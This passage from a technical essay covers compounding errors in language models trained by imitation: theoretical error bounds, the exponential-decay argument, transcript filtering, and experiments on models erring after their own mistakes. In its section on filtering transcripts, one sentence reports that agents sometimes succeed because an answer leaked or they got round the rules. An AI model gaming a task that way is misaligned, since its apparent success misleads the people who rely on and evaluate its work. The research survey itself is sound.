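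Foster and colleagues show that interaction can also fail to help when mistakes are much easier to recover from. Suppose one type of question comes up with probability 1/n, and two policies in the class differ only in how they handle it. After n exchanges, the learner has about a 37% chance of never having seen such a question. In that case it must guess between the two policies, and it is wrong half the time. If the wrong policy earns nothing on these questions, the expected loss is about 0.18 · R/n. Interaction can't prevent this loss, even if each wrong step loses only one point and the expert could take over at any time without further loss, because the learner can ask only about situations it encounters.

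These worst-case lower bounds rule out a method that beats cloning on every problem, but expert correction may still do much better than cloning on some problems, especially those where mistakes are common and repairable.

A learner that knows exactly how the environment responds to each action, as a developer with the verifier's code does, can achieve a lower expected loss even in the worst case. For this setting, Rajaraman and colleagues give an algorithm called MIMIC-MD. It copies the expert in every state that appears in one half of the transcripts. In the remaining states, it chooses actions so that the resulting exchanges resemble those in the other half of the transcripts. For a deterministic expert, this reduces the expected loss to order S · H^1.5/N. The method is hard to apply to language models because every distinct history counts as a separate state and the optimisation problem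 is generally too hard to solve exactly.

### Must success decay exponentially?

A popular argument holds that long outputs from language models are bound to fail. Its best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning. According to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*, LeCun's seminar materials gave the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct as

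P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ,

where e is the chance that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct ones. With an e of 1%, an answer of 100 tokens would be correct only 37% of the time. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of success would halve about every 70 tokens.

The formula is close to the H · L bound. For 50 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, it gives a 95.1% probability of success, and the bound gives at least 95%. But the bound is a minimum that holds even if every departure is fatal. LeCun's argument uses the same figure as the actual probability of success, which requires assuming that every token has the same independent chance of error and that no error is ever repaired. The seminar materials state that the errors are independent, and *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson,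 2025) reports that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) formalizes the argument and states the second assumption explicitly, requiring that adding tokens to two different sequences never brings them closer together. This is reasonable for sum-check, because the prover cannot withdraw a formula, but it is wrong for a model that works with Lean. For example, h1 completed Lean proofs after many failed attempts.

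Miranda proposes a model with two states, on track and off track, and some chance of returning at each step. If the imitator leaves the track with probability 1% per step and returns with probability 10%, its probability of being on track levels off at about 91% as the number of steps grows. Miranda has not yet reported whether this model fits real data better. The forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* links the problem to training data that lack examples of mistakes being corrected, and denies that it comes from generating text token by token.

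The assumption of a constant error rate is also doubtful. When the conditions of Foster and colleagues hold and the reward is a single verdict, the probability of departing at any point in an exchange is of order D/n, regardless of the exchange's length. If that probability were 5%, the average error rate would be about 0.1% per turn in exchanges of 50 turns and 0.01% in exchanges of 500 turns. This result requires training transcripts of the full length, so a model trained only on 50-turn exchanges has no such guarantee at turn 500.

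Error rates can vary within a single output too. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) divides tokens into a few key ones, where the model makes a consequential choice, and many others that the context largely determines. If an output of 1,000 tokens has 20 key tokens, each with a 1% error rate, and the other tokens are almost never wrong, the whole output is correct about 82% of the time. If every token had a 1% error rate, it would be correct about 0.004% of the time.

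Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If the share of these key tokens stayed at 9%, the chance of success would still decay exponentially, only about eleven times more slowly. Slower-than-exponential decay requires the share to shrink as outputs get longer, which they hypothesize but have not measured. The share seems unlikely to shrink in sum-check, where every round requires a new formula that must be exactly right.

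Some data do look roughly exponential. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) uses exponential decay as a baseline for mathematical programming problems and finds that real models come fairly close to it. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine mostly older models on four kinds of synthetic task with up to 32 steps. An exponential curve fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task.

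The details fit less well. In one of Mittal's tasks, an agent has to follow a hidden chain of links, making a tool call at each step. GPT-4o-mini always succeeded with 4 steps but only 20% of the time with 8. If the error rate were constant, a 20% success rate at 8 steps would imply 45% at 4. Across the longer runs, average accuracy per step also fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, and the agents rarely recovered from an error.

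Measurements of AI agents on tasks of different lengths, most of them in software, led to a similar debate. Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents have a constant *hazard rate*, meaning the same chance of failing in each further minute of a task, where minutes are measured by how long a person would take. He withdrew the suggestion in 2026, after other analyses indicated that the hazard declines as a task goes on. But Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success rates at different task lengths cannot establish a declining hazard either, because tasks differ in difficulty.

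Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failure per step on half of its tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. Overall, it succeeds on 63% of 10-step tasks and 31% of 50-step tasks. If every task had the same failure rate per step, 63% success at 10 steps would imply only 10% at 50. The agent's failure rate never changes within a task, but it seems to become more reliable as it goes along because the longer tasks it completes are mostly the easy ones.

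Zhao also tested the error rate directly, giving two open reasoning models a shorter and a longer version of the same task. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared. Much of the drop came from the longer lists in the prompt. An error rate measured on short exchanges can therefore underestimate the rate on long ones, even at the first step.

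## When do the favourable error bounds fail?

Foster and colleagues' bound on imitation error does not grow with the length of the exchange, but it requires a model class that contains the expert's policy and is small relative to the number of transcripts. It also requires the transcripts to be a fair sample of the expert's exchanges. A developer who trains a small model on a strong prover's accepted defences may violate all three conditions.

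### When the model cannot match the expert

If no policy in the class matches the expert, the class is misspecified, and training can at best find the closest policy available. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, measure how near a training method comes to this by its *approximation factor*, C. Let b be the squared Hellinger distance between the expert and the closest policy in the class, measured over complete transcripts. A method has approximation factor C if the policy it returns satisfies

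h² ≤ C · b + e(n),

where e(n) is a sampling error that shrinks to zero as the number of transcripts n grows. If the class contains the expert, b is 0 and C doesn't matter. Otherwise, C · b remains however many transcripts the developer collects. When the verifier always accepts the expert, it rejects the model with probability at most 2h². With b = 0.001 and unlimited data, a factor of 1 therefore guarantees a rejection rate of at most 0.2%, but a factor of 50 guarantees only 10%.

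With ordinary next-token training, the error can exceed that of the best available policy by a factor proportional to H, the length of the exchange. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases in which the best available policy is within ε² of the expert in squared Hellinger distance, but training returns a policy whose squared distance is of order min(1, ε²H).

Their construction translates into a small prover that learns from exchanges of 50 turns. Suppose any departure from the expert's replies leads to rejection, and training has to choose between two policies:

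- *Policy A* copies the expert perfectly except on a rare type of question, which makes up 0.1% of the total. On those questions, it has only a 10% chance of giving the expert's reply at each turn.
- *Policy B* handles the rare questions perfectly. On another type, which makes up 11.5% of the total, it gets the first reply wrong 20% of the time.

Policy A fails on 0.1% of questions and policy B on 2.3%, but B has the lower logarithmic loss. Policy A's loss on each rare question is 50 · (−log 0.1), or about 115, which averages out to 0.115 per exchange. Policy B's loss is −log 0.8, or about 0.22, on the 11.5% of questions where it sometimes gets the first reply wrong, which averages out to 0.026. Training therefore selects the policy that fails 23 times as often, and more transcripts only make that selection more certain.

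The verifier rejects a failed defence only once, however many of its replies are wrong, whereas the loss includes a penalty for all 50 replies. At 100 turns the penalty doubles, so a policy that fails twice as often as B could still beat A.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that if the model always gives each of the expert's replies at least 1/W of the probability the expert gives it, the factor is of order H · log W for a fixed level of confidence. Without this minimum probability, the factor can be infinite.

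### Would a better training objective help?

An approximation factor that doesn't depend on length is possible in principle. Rohatgi and colleagues get one from the *ρ-estimator*, a method from statistics that compares policies in pairs. It takes the ratio of the probabilities that the two policies assign to each whole transcript and converts it into a score between −1 and 1. One hopeless exchange can then shift the comparison by at most 1 instead of 115, and policy A wins. But the method has to find the policy that does best against its strongest rival, and this search is impractical for large models.

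Changing the loss at each step is much easier, but it can't remove the worst-case dependence on length. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any objective that adds up separate losses for each step can have a factor of order H, even with unlimited data. The result also covers some forms of online imitation, including Forward, which trains a separate policy for each step on histories produced by its earlier policies. Training on the learner's own histories is therefore not enough by itself to remove this dependence.

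This theorem has two weaknesses as a guide to practice. It assumes separate parameters for each step, whereas a language model uses the same network at every step. Also, the best policy in the construction has a squared distance from the expert of only 2^(−H), which is about 10⁻¹⁵ for 50 steps, and 50 times that is still negligible. The choice between policies A and B doesn't have the second weakness, but it concerns only logarithmic loss. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether other interactive methods can avoid the barrier.

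A completely different algorithm might do better, but the computation required would limit the improvement. Rohatgi and colleagues study a simple kind of language model that computes each token's probability from a weighted sum of fixed features. They assume that learning parities with noise, a standard problem in cryptography, is hard, and show that no efficient algorithm can then guarantee a constant factor for these models, or even one that grows only with the logarithm of H. This does not rule out a factor such as √H. For a vocabulary of two tokens, they reduce the factor from H to about H/K by learning K tokens at a time, but the computation required rises steeply with K.

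The hardness result does not apply when the learner has access to the probability the expert assigned to each token, as it often does when the expert is another model. In that case, Rohatgi and colleagues suggest mixing a small share of the expert's probability into the learner's before taking the logarithm. This limits the penalty for any one token and keeps the factor close to H, even if the learner assigns almost no probability to some of the expert's tokens.

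### Weak students and missing information

A small model may be unable to do in one step what a strong prover does in one step. This could explain part of the gain from annotated transcripts in the experiment on greatest common divisors. If the transformer couldn't compute the coefficients directly, plain transcripts trained it to imitate a policy outside its class. Longer training might also have narrowed the gap, so the experiment doesn't establish misspecification.

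Missing information can have the same effect. When a program creates factoring problems by multiplying primes, a model given only the product has no known efficient way to recover the primes, however many such transcripts it trains on. In a milder case, a transcript contains a prover's final replies but not its private reasoning, so the student has to reproduce the content of the replies without the working that led to them.

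A weak student may do better with a different defence from the expert's, such as a longer one with easier steps. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that cannot replicate the expert everywhere, such as robots whose bodies or sensors differ from those of the people they imitate. It uses *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from the demonstrations and then improves the learner's behaviour according to that reward. The paper proves that an efficient version of this method avoids compounding errors under a condition called reward-agnostic policy completeness. The learner has to act in its environment during training, so recorded transcripts alone are not enough.

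### When many defences are correct

The bound of Foster and colleagues avoids the 1/k limit on agreement, but it still requires a class that contains the expert's way of choosing among correct defences. How the expert chooses can be much harder to learn than which defences are correct. In a collection of human proofs, for example, the choices reflect the habits of many writers.

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, therefore make an assumption about the reward instead. They suppose that the learner knows a small class of possible reward functions, each specifying the correct answers to every question. The demonstrator may choose among the correct answers in any way. Joshi and colleagues show that maximum likelihood can fail at any sample size, even with two possible reward functions.

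In one of their examples, the learner doesn't know the judge's standards. The judge accepts the defences on one of two lists. List 1 has 10 defences, list 2 has 11, and only one defence is on both. The judge uses list 2, and the demonstrator always gives the shared defence. The learner considers two policies, one that picks a defence at random from list 1 and one that picks at random from list 2.

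Every demonstration has a probability of 1/10 under the list 1 policy and 1/11 under the list 2 policy. Maximum likelihood therefore selects list 1, and the judge accepts the resulting defences only 10% of the time. After 100 demonstrations, the data are about 14,000 times as likely under list 1, the wrong policy, as under list 2, the right one. A policy that repeated the demonstrated defence would have worked every time, but it is not in the class.

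A larger class that allows every way of choosing among correct answers would include the demonstrator's policy, but maximum likelihood can fail there too. Suppose each question has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and the learner assumes that either only 0 is ever correct or both answers always are. Only 0 is correct, so every demonstration shows 0. A policy that answers 0 to the questions in the training data and 1 to all others still has the highest possible likelihood, because the likelihood depends only on questions in the training data. If all questions are equally common and there are 100 times as many questions as demonstrations, this policy is right at most 1% of the time.

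The second example tells us less about actual training than the first, because many policies tie for the highest likelihood and only some of them fail. A neural network trained on only zeros would probably answer 0 to new questions as well.

Joshi and colleagues' alternative learner keeps a weight for each possible reward function, starting at 1. It gives the answer that has the most total weight behind it, then sees a correct demonstration and updates the weights:

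- If a reward function counts the demonstration as wrong, its weight drops to 0.
- If it counts the demonstration as correct but the learner's answer as wrong, its weight doubles.
- If it counts both as correct, its weight stays the same.

The total weight never increases, because the learner's answer had at least as much weight supporting it as the demonstration did, so the update removes at least as much weight as it adds. The true reward function never loses weight, and its weight doubles each time the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2^M, which cannot exceed the starting total |R|, the number of reward functions. So the learner makes at most log₂|R| mistakes, or 19 for a million reward functions, even though it gets no feedback on whether its answers are correct. For random questions with correct demonstrations, its error rate is of order log|R|/m after m demonstrations,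 however many correct answers each question has.

This learner is right from the start in both examples, because both reward functions accept the shared defence in one example and the answer 0 in the other. However, a direct implementation needs a separate weight for each reward function, which could mean up to 2^32,000,000 weights for a reward model with a million 32-bit parameters. The result shows that correct demonstrations can contain enough information for a learner to succeed where maximum likelihood fails, but it isn't yet a practical way to train language models.

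The setting also differs from an interactive proof. Joshi and colleagues treat a complete response as one action, and extend this to exchanges where each action fully determines what comes next. That extension does not cover a verifier that draws random queries. And if the developer has the verifier's code, they know which defences it accepts. The problem is therefore most relevant to human or learned judges, whose standards a model has to infer from the arguments they accepted.

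### Allowing several attempts

In *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, Chakraborty and Ma (2026) ask how many demonstrations a learner needs if it can return k answers to each question and only the best one counts. Their demonstrator may be wrong, unlike the verifier in the examples so far. A learner that returns a single answer can need on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations to match the demonstrator's success rate to within ε, but on the order of 1/ε is enough if it returns two or more. For an ε of 1%, that is roughly 10,000 demonstrations compared with 100, ignoring the other factors in the bounds.

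A second attempt can remove the need to learn which answer the demonstrator prefers. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the demonstrator gives the correct one 52% of the time. A learner with one attempt needs thousands of demonstrations to detect this slight preference, while a learner with two can return both answers, one of which must be correct.

More attempts also help when the class of reward functions is large. With N reward functions and k attempts, the number of demonstrations needed grows with log N / log k, so going from two attempts to eight cuts this part of the requirement to a third. This reduction can disappear if the learner has to match the demonstrator under every reward function in the class at once, but the improvement from 1/ε² to 1/ε remains.

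Allowing several attempts does little harm in Lean, but it weakens an interactive proof with a larger soundness error. If the verifier in the sum-check example allowed ten exchanges with new random numbers and accepted the answer if any of them succeeded, the upper bound on the probability of accepting a false answer would rise from 4% to about 33%.

### Keeping only accepted transcripts

Developers usually train on exchanges that ended in acceptance. This removes bad examples but also changes how often the model sees what happens after a mistake. The following numbers are made up for illustration.

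A prover takes part in 1,000 exchanges and makes a slip in 200 of them. After half of these slips, it goes back and corrects the error, and the verifier accepts 40% of the time. After the other half, it carries on without correcting the error, and the verifier accepts 10% of the time. The verifier accepts every exchange without a slip. The last row of the table assumes that, after a slip, a student corrects the error exactly as often as the prover does.

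| | All exchanges | Accepted only | Accepted, without slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | 1,000 | 850 | 800 |
| Exchanges with a slip | 200 | 50 | 0 |
| Share of slips the prover went back to correct | 50% | 80% | – |
| Student's acceptance rate after a slip | 25% | 34% | Unknown |

Keeping only accepted exchanges improves the examples of what to do after a slip, but leaves only a quarter as many of them. That may be too few if there are many kinds of slip. Only 6% of the remaining transcripts contain a slip, so a weaker student that slips in 40% of its exchanges would face histories with slips about seven times as often in use as in training. If the developer also removes every transcript with a visible error, the student has no examples of recovery.

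Evidence from agents suggests that filtering can help a great deal when the unfiltered data are poor. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) fine-tuned the language model GLM-4.6 on its own transcripts of long tasks. The average benchmark score was 0.421 with a quality filter and 0.205 without one. *LEAF* (2026) tried to learn from failures by labelling each robot demonstration as a success or a failure during training, then prompting the robot with the success label. The robots learned little from the failures, and because total training time was fixed, training on them left less time for successful examples.

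It can also be useful to select transcripts by how the agent worked, rather than by whether it succeeded. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) compared the two approaches for agents that fine-tune other language models. Selecting by how the agent worked gave an overall score of 30.66, against 26.13 for selecting by outcome. Selecting by outcome improved results in eight of the 12 test settings, against seven for the other filter, but in two settings the resulting agent never completed a successful run. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) gives a reason to look beyond the outcome. An agent can succeed because the answer leaked or it got round the rules, while a failed attempt may contain a sound diagnosis and a useful correction.

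The most direct evidence that error-free transcripts lack useful training data comes from *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026), which trained tool-using agents to analyse satellite and aerial images. Agents trained on successful transcripts that included failed attempts and recoveries scored lower on the study's EIR metric, where lower is better, than agents trained on error-free expert transcripts. EIR fell further and task accuracy rose when the agents saw the faulty actions as context but were not trained to reproduce them, so the training data still included the history after a mistake.

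Some developers now deliberately include recoveries in their training data. *VeriGraph* (2026), a system for data analysis, keeps a small share of transcripts with mistakes that the agent later overcame, and *ReTerm* (2026) collects a teacher's repairs of the student's own failed attempts. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of command-line agents, finds that recoverable failures remain underrepresented in training data.

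Filtering out incorrect solutions also hides which mistakes a model makes repeatedly. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) examined many attempts by one model at the same mathematical problems, without any follow-up questions. On some problems, the model's wrong attempts kept arriving at the same answer, which suggests a systematic misunderstanding.

None of these studies involved a verifier that questions a prover, and the value of recovery examples depends on whether the exchange allows recovery. Transcripts of corrections are relevant in Lean, where a model can revise a failed step. In sum-check, accepted transcripts contain almost no examples of what to do after a wrong formula, but this matters little because no later reply could reliably make up for the error.

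## Do language models err more after their own mistakes?

The error bounds for imitation are based on the worst case once a model departs from the expert, so they don't show what the model actually does next. Where an exchange allows repairs, as in Lean or before a judge, the outcome depends heavily on whether one mistake makes others more likely. Several experiments test this by planting errors in a model's history and measuring the accuracy of its next steps.

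### Keeping a running total

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) introduces a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and reports the new total.

Suppose the first three words are worth 46, −19 and 25, so the correct totals are 46, 27 and 52. A model that reports 46, 28 and 53 has made one mistake. Its third total is also wrong, but it added 25 to 28 correctly. Two measures treat that third turn differently:

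- *Turn accuracy* is the share of runs in which the model updates its previous total correctly at a given turn, even if that total was already wrong.
- *Task accuracy* is the share of runs with no mistake up to and including that turn.

If every turn had the same independent probability p of being correct, task accuracy after H turns would be p^H. It would fall to one half at

H = ln(1/2) / ln p,

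which is 69 turns for a p of 99% and 693 turns for a p of 99.9%. LeCun's formula (1 − e)ⁿ rests on the same assumptions, but Sinha and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from them. Once accuracy is high, a small gain per turn greatly extends the tasks a model can finish.

They tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any working. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. If accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, 86% of runs would still have had no mistakes by then. Turn accuracy fell as the runs went on, though larger models stayed accurate for more turns.

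Earlier mistakes can't explain this early loss, because a run has no earlier mistakes until it makes its first one. The models stayed close to perfect when they only had to look up numbers or add two numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they were given the numbers directly and had to keep a running total. The difficulty seems to come from keeping the total while looking up numbers.

### Planting mistakes in the history

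Earlier mistakes could still explain why turn accuracy keeps falling later in a run, but the longer history alone could also make a model less accurate.

To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format and chose what share of them was wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100. If all the earlier answers are correct, any drop from the first turn must come from the length of the history. If the share of wrong answers then rises while the turn stays fixed at 100, any further drop must come from the mistakes. Both effects appeared:

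| Models | Accuracy at turn 100, correct history | Effect of more wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 32 billion parameters, answering directly | Below the first turn, but better in larger models | Accuracy falls further |
| Over 200 billion parameters, answering directly | Almost perfect | Accuracy still falls |
| Qwen3 models that reason before answering | Stable | None, even if every earlier answer is wrong |

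Sinha and colleagues call a model's tendency to err more after its own mistakes *self-conditioning*. Larger models handled long histories much better, but size alone did not prevent wrong answers in those histories from leading to more errors.

Some of the planted histories contained only mistakes, whereas a model with 99% turn accuracy makes about one mistake in 100 turns. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is when a good model makes an occasional mistake.

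Sinha and colleagues also read failed transcripts from three agent benchmarks. They estimated that about 20% of failures on GAIA (general research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) resembled self-conditioning, with agents repeating earlier mistakes until they failed. This is weaker evidence, since an agent may also repeat a mistake because it doesn't know a better action.

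### Why would one mistake lead to another?

One explanation is covariate shift, meaning that the training data contains too few histories with mistakes for the model to learn how to continue from them. Another explanation applies even with unlimited training data. Language models learn from text by many writers, and a text with one mistake is more likely to come from a careless writer, so the model predicts more mistakes after the first.

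Suppose 90% of writers get 1% of their steps wrong and the other 10%, who are careless, get 30% wrong. A model that imitates this mixture perfectly has a 3.9% chance of making a mistake on the first step. After a mistake, there is a 77% probability that text like this came from a careless writer, so the model's chance of a mistake on the next step rises to 23%. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the model already predicts these writers correctly.

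Sinha and colleagues suggest a similar cause. Much of a model's training teaches it to produce the most likely continuation, and larger models are better at this. They did not fine-tune any model on the running-total task, and they note that doing so might change the results. Their experiment is therefore evidence about general language models, and a prover trained on accepted transcripts might behave differently.

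*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) examines imitation training more closely. Li and Goyal interrupted a model's reasoning on a question it could solve, inserted the beginning of its own reasoning about a different question, and let it continue. On questions that all 15 models had always solved, the models still reached the right answer 74.9% of the time in mathematics and 59.1% in coding. General ability did not reliably predict recovery. The strongest mathematics model, AM-Thinking-32B, recovered 33.4% of the time, while the much weaker Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4%.

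Li and Goyal then trained student models on transcripts from different teachers. When a teacher recovered poorly, so did its students, even when every transcript led to a correct answer. Checking that demonstrations are correct therefore does not ensure that a student learns to recover. However, the inserted text was off-topic rather than wrong, so the test measures recovery from a distraction. A mistake that fits the question may be harder to notice.

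### Carrying a wrong value forward

A mistake can also spoil later turns without making the model any more error-prone. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, separates these possibilities with a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model has to do three things:

- *Recognise duplicates*: say whether the same record has come up before, up to 300 steps earlier.
- *Process the record*: copy its code in capitals and add two numbers.
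- *Keep a counter*: write the number of records so far, which rises by 1 each time.

Qwen3-8B, answering without reasoning first, made no counter mistakes in 8,000 steps. Its errors in processing records stayed below 0.5% per step. The rate of first errors in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the ledger to 1.1% in the second. The task gets harder because the duplicates that are farthest apart can appear only late in the ledger. False alarms rose from 1 in 3,860 new records to 39 in 3,740.

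The error rate still rose when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, although that comparison rests on only five late errors. So a model can become less accurate over a long exchange even if it has made no earlier errors.

Serval also changed the counter in one of the model's own answers to 10 above the true value. In all 20 runs, the model carried on from the wrong number and never corrected it. Each later turn was accurate by Sinha and colleagues' definition, since the model correctly added 1 to the previous value. A prover can fail in the same way if it reasons correctly from a false claim it made earlier.

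When a reminder of the true count came before every message, the model returned to that count within two steps in all 20 runs. Reminders also worked when irrelevant text came before each record. The counter failed in 15 of 20 runs without reminders, in none with an exact reminder each time, and in 19 with neutral text of the same length instead. A single reminder was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one after their first counter error, five never recovered and four recovered but later made errors again.

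The reminders came from a program that tracked the true count. A Lean compiler gives similar reminders when it lists the goals still to prove, but a judge may have no reliable record. The experiment also used one small model and an unusually simple counter, so the results could differ for a longer argument.

### When does thinking help?

*Thinking models* write out their reasoning before each answer, and are usually trained to do so with reinforcement learning. In the running-total experiment, Qwen3's thinking mode removed self-conditioning completely. Sinha and colleagues found that these models did not refer to their earlier answers in their reasoning. They could presumably recalculate the total from the words, which were still in the conversation. The software also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so no faulty reasoning remained for the models to copy.

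Gemma3 models asked to work step by step still became less accurate as the planted error rate rose. Asking models to check their previous total at each turn had mixed results, because the checks used up context and sometimes contained new arithmetic errors. Keeping only the most recent turns in the history improved performance, but this could be because it removed earlier errors or because it made the history shorter.

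Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, found that thinking offers much less protection on harder problems. They gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check each solution before writing their own. The wrong solutions came from strong open models, and the problems were ones that those models sometimes solved and sometimes didn't. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 21 problems from the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, with 16 attempts at each:

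| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution | Two wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4 | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 84.8 | 85.7 |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4 | 65.5 | 64.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0 | 48.5 | 49.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6 | 20.5 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7 | 36.9 | 41.4 |

The strongest models lost little accuracy, but GPT-OSS-20B lost almost two thirds of its accuracy. Stating that the earlier solution was wrong did not remove the effect. On an arithmetic puzzle called the Game of 24, the new solutions were still structured like the wrong ones. Even after correctly identifying a solution as wrong, GPT-OSS-20B remained far less accurate than it was without an earlier solution, while the Nemotron models largely recovered. GPT-OSS-20B also became less accurate when it repeatedly revised its own answers.

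Both studies tested Qwen3 models but got opposite results, likely because the histories contained different kinds of content. The history in the running-total experiment contained only wrong numbers, which give a model no reasoning to follow. Cheng and colleagues supplied whole solutions, and a model can reject a solution's answer but still adopt its approach. A prover's earlier turns usually contain arguments, so Cheng and colleagues' study is probably the closer comparison.

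Training can reduce the effect. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it found an error in an earlier solution. This raised its accuracy after one wrong solution from 17.5% to 40.6% on problems from the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition. Without an earlier solution, the original model scored 51.9%. The fine-tuned model also made less use of correct earlier solutions, which would be a serious drawback for a prover whose earlier turns are mostly right.

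The benefit of thinking also varies by task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) measured how often models reached a correct answer after at least one detected failure in their reasoning. Thinking models recovered two to three times as often as ordinary ones on some tasks, but less often on LogiQA2, a test of logical reasoning.

### Conversations that start badly

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied mistakes that models make because they lack information. They split each instruction into several facts and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. In one example, the user first asks how long someone needs to prepare for a snowball fight, and only later says how many snowballs that person can make in an hour.

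Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task and found that average performance was 39% lower when the instruction was given in parts over a conversation than when it was given all at once. The models' best runs became only 16% worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled. Models tended to guess at missing details, propose a full answer too early and then rely on it after the user had supplied new facts. They conclude that models which take a wrong turn in a conversation do not recover. The two thinking models they tested, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. These two gave longer replies, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

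A follow-up test with two models helps to separate missing information from the effect of earlier turns. The scores are averages over four of the tasks:

| How the model received the facts | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All in one list | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One per turn, repeating earlier facts each time | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One per turn, repeating all facts at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

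In the last row, the final message listed everything GPT-4o needed, yet it scored 14 points lower than when it received the same list at the start. The main difference was the earlier conversation, including the model's own premature answers.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the loss to a gap between what users mean and what models understand, rather than to a lack of ability. It reports that rewriting vague messages as explicit instructions greatly reduced the loss. A prover usually has the full question from the start, so it needs to guess less. It may still commit too early if it answers an ambiguous query before the verifier clarifies its point.

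### Long tasks in 2026

The models in these experiments are mostly from 2025, so their step counts are out of date. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could add 2,176 dictionary values in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. If errors were constant and independent, those lengths would correspond to accuracies of about 99.99% and 99.95% per value, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points would account for a fivefold difference in length.

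More recent measurements use realistic work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the *50% time horizon*. Its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that an agent is predicted to complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes from METR's tests of public models that capabilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the updated tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon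 trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the growth rate by less than 10%.

An agent that could not repair any mistake would need 99.95% accuracy per step to succeed half the time on a 24-hour task, if each minute were one step. Agents that complete long tasks probably repair many of their mistakes, since software tasks let them run their code and read error messages. But a time horizon measures only task completion, so it can't show how often one mistake led to another.

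### Mistakes in proofs and arguments

Some tests come closer to justification. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) started models with reasoning that contained a calculation error or an unjustified step. The models typically built on the error instead of correcting it. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) generated several new continuations from the last valid step before a failure. Some reached the correct answer, so at least some failures came from one bad continuation rather than from the model's inability to solve the problem.

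*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) examined formal proofs by nine leading models. In one proof, GPT-5.2 made the elementary mistake of inferring A15 from "A16 or A15". The researchers took one faulty step from each incorrect proof and asked the model that wrote it whether the conclusion followed from the premises. The models correctly answered no every time.

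The models therefore had the knowledge to avoid these mistakes but failed to use it while writing a proof. An earlier error could be the cause, but so could the length of the proof or the need to reach a particular conclusion. The test did not vary these factors separately, so it can't distinguish between them.

There is even less evidence about arguments in ordinary language. Newsroom America reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's tests. Those tests measured how well models judge arguments, and a model that judges poorly could still defend its own answers well.

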